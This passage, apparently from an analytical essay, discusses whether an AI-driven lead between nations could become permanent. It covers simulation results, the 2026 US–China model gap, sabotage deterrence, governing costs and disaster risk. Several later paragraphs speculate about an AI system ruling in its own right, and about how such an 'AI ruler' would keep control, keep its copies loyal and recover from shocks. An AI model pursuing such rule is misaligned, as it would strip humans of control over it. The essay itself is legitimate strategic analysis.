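These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not odds. About five-eighths of the runs, or 2,500, assume that an advantage in AI quality is self-reinforcing. Those runs produced 1,942 of the 2,024 hundredfold leads. In the remaining 1,500 or so, the leader got that far ahead only 82 times, about 5 per cent. The most dramatic result therefore depends mainly on one disputed assumption about AI research.

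The milder results may favour the leader too. Nobody has measured how much a country would learn from using AI at this scale, so Sytsma let β and ρ take any value between 0 and 1. The lead would widen for about 83 per cent of these values if a and b were 0.2 and hardware were plentiful.

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do in the runs that ended in a hundredfold lead. In one test, the follower waited until the leader was five times as rich, then took strong measures to restrict the leader's chips, supply chains and learning. This prevented a hundredfold lead within the twenty years in 93 per cent of cases where better AI did not help to improve AI further, but in only 12 per cent of cases where it did. Acting much earlier raised the second figure to about 25 per cent. The test assumes that the follower controls something the leader needs, as China controls rare-earth metals. A leader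 five times as rich might have found another supplier by then.

Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and stays under its owners' control. He finds that a lead could still reinforce itself if some human work remained necessary, though probably at a different speed. The model leaves out alliances, wars and most trade. It also leaves out the possibility that copying gets easier as the gap grows, which Sytsma says would keep the gap finite. The assumption of control suits a person who rules through obedient AI. An AI system that ruled in its own right might benefit from the same feedback loops, but only if its copies and successors stayed loyal to it.

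### The lead over followers in 2026

The best Chinese AI models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months, according to the research group Epoch AI. In early 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed ones by Epoch AI's measure. Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap for open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, The Decoder reports.

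In July 2026 China seemed to be closing the gap with American AI. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which upset American estimates of a lead of six to twelve months, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it third in the world, but it did much worse at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models completed 28.5.

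The size of the US lead over China in AI evidently depends a great deal on the test. By December the top Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had fallen to twelfth place on Artificial Analysis's index, scoring 47 against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. But Artificial Analysis had made its tests harder in late October, and the Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) points out in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* that the same Kimi model had ranked fourth under the old ones. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the gap had shrunk to a record low of about 3 per cent. In November, Ahmed (2026) suggested in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could grow to nine months.

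Whether a lead lasts depends less on its size than on how easily rivals can copy it and how much it speeds up the leader's own progress. 祁 argues that American companies are making their models harder to copy while using them more in their own research. Anthropic said in February that teams linked to three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, and it has since restricted such use. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, probably mainly because the company uses AI in its research. If a follower started seven months behind and kept to the old pace, after a year it would need about 18 months at that pace to reach the leader's current level. But Chinese companies can also use AI in their research, and 祁 accepts that there is not yet enough evidence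 of a lasting difference in speed.

Countries that build no leading models depend on those that do. Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* describes how Anthropic initially released its Mythos model only to selected American organisations in 2026, giving a few of them a head start of about two months. Even a short delay can matter in hacking or financial trading, where a good model is no use if an opponent has a better one.

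### Would rivals sabotage the leader?

A leader that never invaded anyone might still frighten its rivals into acting against it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that great powers would not let any one of them gain sole control of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Such AI would put the others at the leader's mercy or, if the leader lost control of it, endanger everyone.

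Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any AI project that comes close to achieving dominance. A rival could begin by spying, then use cyberattacks to spoil the training of a model, and finally bomb data centres or power stations. They call this deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction", after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and think the great powers are already in this position. To make it more stable, they recommend that governments say in advance how they would respond to a bid for dominance, and build data centres far from cities.

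One weakness in the analogy with nuclear war is that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while AI improves gradually and a company may make a software breakthrough without building anything a satellite can see. A rival might therefore act too late, or attack a project that was no threat.

Sabotage also tends to delay a programme rather than end it. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor, and Saddam Hussein responded with a larger secret programme. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, but Iran soon replaced them.

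Attacking a nuclear power is also much more dangerous than attacking Iraq or Iran. In 1963 American officials sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action against China's nuclear programme. The Soviets showed no interest, the United States decided not to attack alone, and China tested a bomb the next year.

Even so, sabotage could erase a short lead. A seven-month delay would wipe out the average American lead since 2023. But the rival would have to keep up the sabotage while the leader buried its data centres, spread them out and used its own AI to defend them. Sabotage is therefore a more plausible way to stop a bid for dominance than to bring down an established AI ruler.

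An established ruler could still face a coalition unless it already had more than half of all power. AI might help hold such a coalition together, because members could entrust their weapons to systems that would fight if any member were attacked. That would make it harder for a member to stay out of the war. But the countries Leicht describes would risk losing access to the best AI, and a leader could offer that access to any country that stayed neutral.

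### What ruling would still cost

AI could make an empire much cheaper to run by doing the work of governors, clerks and garrisons. In the earlier model of expansion, an empire with territory A had a surplus of 10A − A². If AI halved the costs, the surplus would be 10A − A²/2, and the most profitable size would double from 5 to 10. But defence costs depend on how strong rivals are. If a neighbour could also build cheap AI soldiers, each side would need more of them to match the other, and much of the saving would disappear.

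Distance would matter less on Earth, because a message can reach the other side of the planet in about a tenth of a second, though heavy equipment would still take time to move. Beyond Earth, even messages are slow. In the early nineteenth century, a governor in Calcutta could wait ten months for a reply from London. A governor at the nearest star would wait more than eight years, and so would have to make nearly every decision alone.

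AI officials would need electricity and chips instead of salaries. A government that ran on ten million chips, each using 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, would need 15 gigawatts, about as much as fifteen large nuclear reactors produce. If each chip lasted five years, the government would have to replace two million a year, so anyone who could stop its chip factories could weaken it without fighting its army.

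Energy would eventually limit growth as well. People use about 20 terawatts of power, while Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use doubled every year, it would exceed the sunlight Earth absorbs within thirteen years, and the waste heat would make the planet uninhabitable well before then. A leader confined to Earth would have to stop growing, and followers could catch up.

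Davidson suggests that the leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space while still ahead, because less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. He is unsure whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take more than 60 per cent of those resources. But a country with 90 per cent of output would need only a proportional share to make its lead permanent.

### Disasters, with and without rivals

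Epidemics badly damaged the Inca and Roman empires. Disease could not infect an AI ruler, but it could kill a person who ruled through AI, or the technicians that either kind of ruler might need. Machines are also vulnerable to shocks of their own. In 1989 a solar storm cut off electricity across the Canadian province of Quebec for about nine hours, and a storm in 1859 was much stronger. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers within hours. A ruler could prepare by keeping spare equipment in many places and updating only a few systems at a time, but this would cost money that a rival might be spending on weapons.

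Disasters are most dangerous to a ruler whose rivals are nearly as strong. If a ruler with a strength of 100 loses half, a rival with 60 can attack before the ruler recovers, while a rival with 20 probably cannot. In 1755 an earthquake destroyed much of Lisbon, the capital of the Portuguese empire. Spain invaded Portugal seven years later, but British troops helped drive the invaders out, and Portugal kept Brazil.

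If an AI ruler already controlled everything, no competitor could overtake it and no foreign coalition could form against it. It could spend much less on weapons and more on spare power stations and chip factories. After a disaster, it could take decades to rebuild, because no outside power could attack while it was weak. A disaster would end its rule only by destroying its ability to recover or by creating a rival.

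The second danger would grow with distance. If a solar storm cut the links between two continents for several months, the AI systems on each would have to govern alone and might come to interpret the ruler's aims differently. Rome needed fourteen years to recover Gaul after Postumus broke away, but an AI ruler could probably end such a split on Earth much sooner. If a government broke away at another star, the ruler wouldn't hear about it for more than four years.
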